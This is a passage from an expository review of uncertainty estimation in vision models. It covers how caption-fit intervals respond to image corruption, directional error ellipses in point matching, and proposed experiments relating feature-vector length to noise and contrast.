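Gomes and colleagues altered images from one of the benchmarks to see how the intervals respond to damage. Moderate blur widened the typical interval from about 0.40 to 0.45. Noise, compression, covered patches and warping increased the average width by 0.01 to 0.03, while changes in contrast left it the same. An estimate of uncertainty should behave this way if the contrast changes were mild enough to preserve the content.

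Very heavy blur narrowed the intervals again. Gomes and colleagues think the images had become so distorted that the model could rate the captions as poor fits with little uncertainty. The model had less information about the scene, but its ratings were more certain, whereas a measure of image quality would have kept getting worse. The result shows why uncertainty has to be about a particular question, in this case how well a caption fits an image.

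The intervals were also wider for paintings than for the natural photographs that resembled the training data. Paintings are both less like the training data and more open to interpretation, and Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate these two causes.

Uncertainty can also have a direction. *Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that find the same physical point in two photographs of a scene. These systems first choose a coarse cell in the second photograph and then refine the position within a small window. The usual uncertainty estimate comes from the refinement step, so it can't exceed about 10 pixels even when the system has chosen the wrong cell and the true point is hundreds of pixels away.

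Hoang and colleagues combined a narrow error distribution for correct cells with a wide one for wrong cells. Nine parameters, fitted on 200 pairs of photographs, set the widths and the probability that a cell is wrong. This raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual error from 0.24 to 0.36. A strong local match can therefore be a poor guide to whether the overall answer is right, much as a strong feature response can be.

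The model predicts horizontal and vertical errors separately, and Hoang and colleagues drew them as ellipses around each matched point. Blurring a photograph horizontally stretched the ellipses mainly sideways, and blurring it vertically stretched them mainly up and down. They give examples but no measurements, though the result makes sense because horizontal blur obscures a point's horizontal position much more than its vertical position.

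A single magnitude can't express such a difference. If horizontal blur caused typical errors of 8 pixels sideways and 2 pixels vertically, and vertical blur did the reverse, the magnitude could be the same for both, so it couldn't indicate which coordinate to trust. Two numbers, one for each coordinate, still couldn't represent the direction of diagonal blur. Both errors would increase equally, and the ellipse would grow without tilting. Shi and Jain's separate variances for each dimension of a face's vector have the same limit.

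### Tests still missing for magnitude

Several of the most informative experiments on feature magnitude don't seem to have been published. One would vary noise while keeping the images' mean and contrast fixed, and report both feature magnitude and recognition errors. Murphy and colleagues measured magnitude under noise but didn't match the contrast.

Another test would be to plot feature length against contrast in ordinary networks and check that recognition accuracy stayed the same. Das and Chaudhari came closest to this, using two levels of contrast in one self-supervised network. Without the accuracy at each level, we can't tell whether the short vectors at 10% contrast were a mistake or correctly reflected that the images were harder to recognize.

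There also seems to be no test of feature length on sharp images that lie halfway between two classes, with and without similar images in the training data. Webb and colleagues' overlapping digits could be used for this, and only the feature lengths would still need measuring. Faces would be more relevant to border control, because a vivid photograph that fits two enrolled travellers equally well might be wrongly accepted because of its quality score.

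The interpretation of vector length as a concentration has yet to be tested by measuring the scatter directly. A researcher could take a sharp portrait, add different random noise of the same strength to many copies, and measure how far the directions of their feature vectors fall from the original's. Repeating this for many portraits and noise levels would show whether shorter vectors scatter more widely, and by the amount the model predicts. Dimming all the copies would then show whether length still matched the scatter when only the signal's scale had changed.
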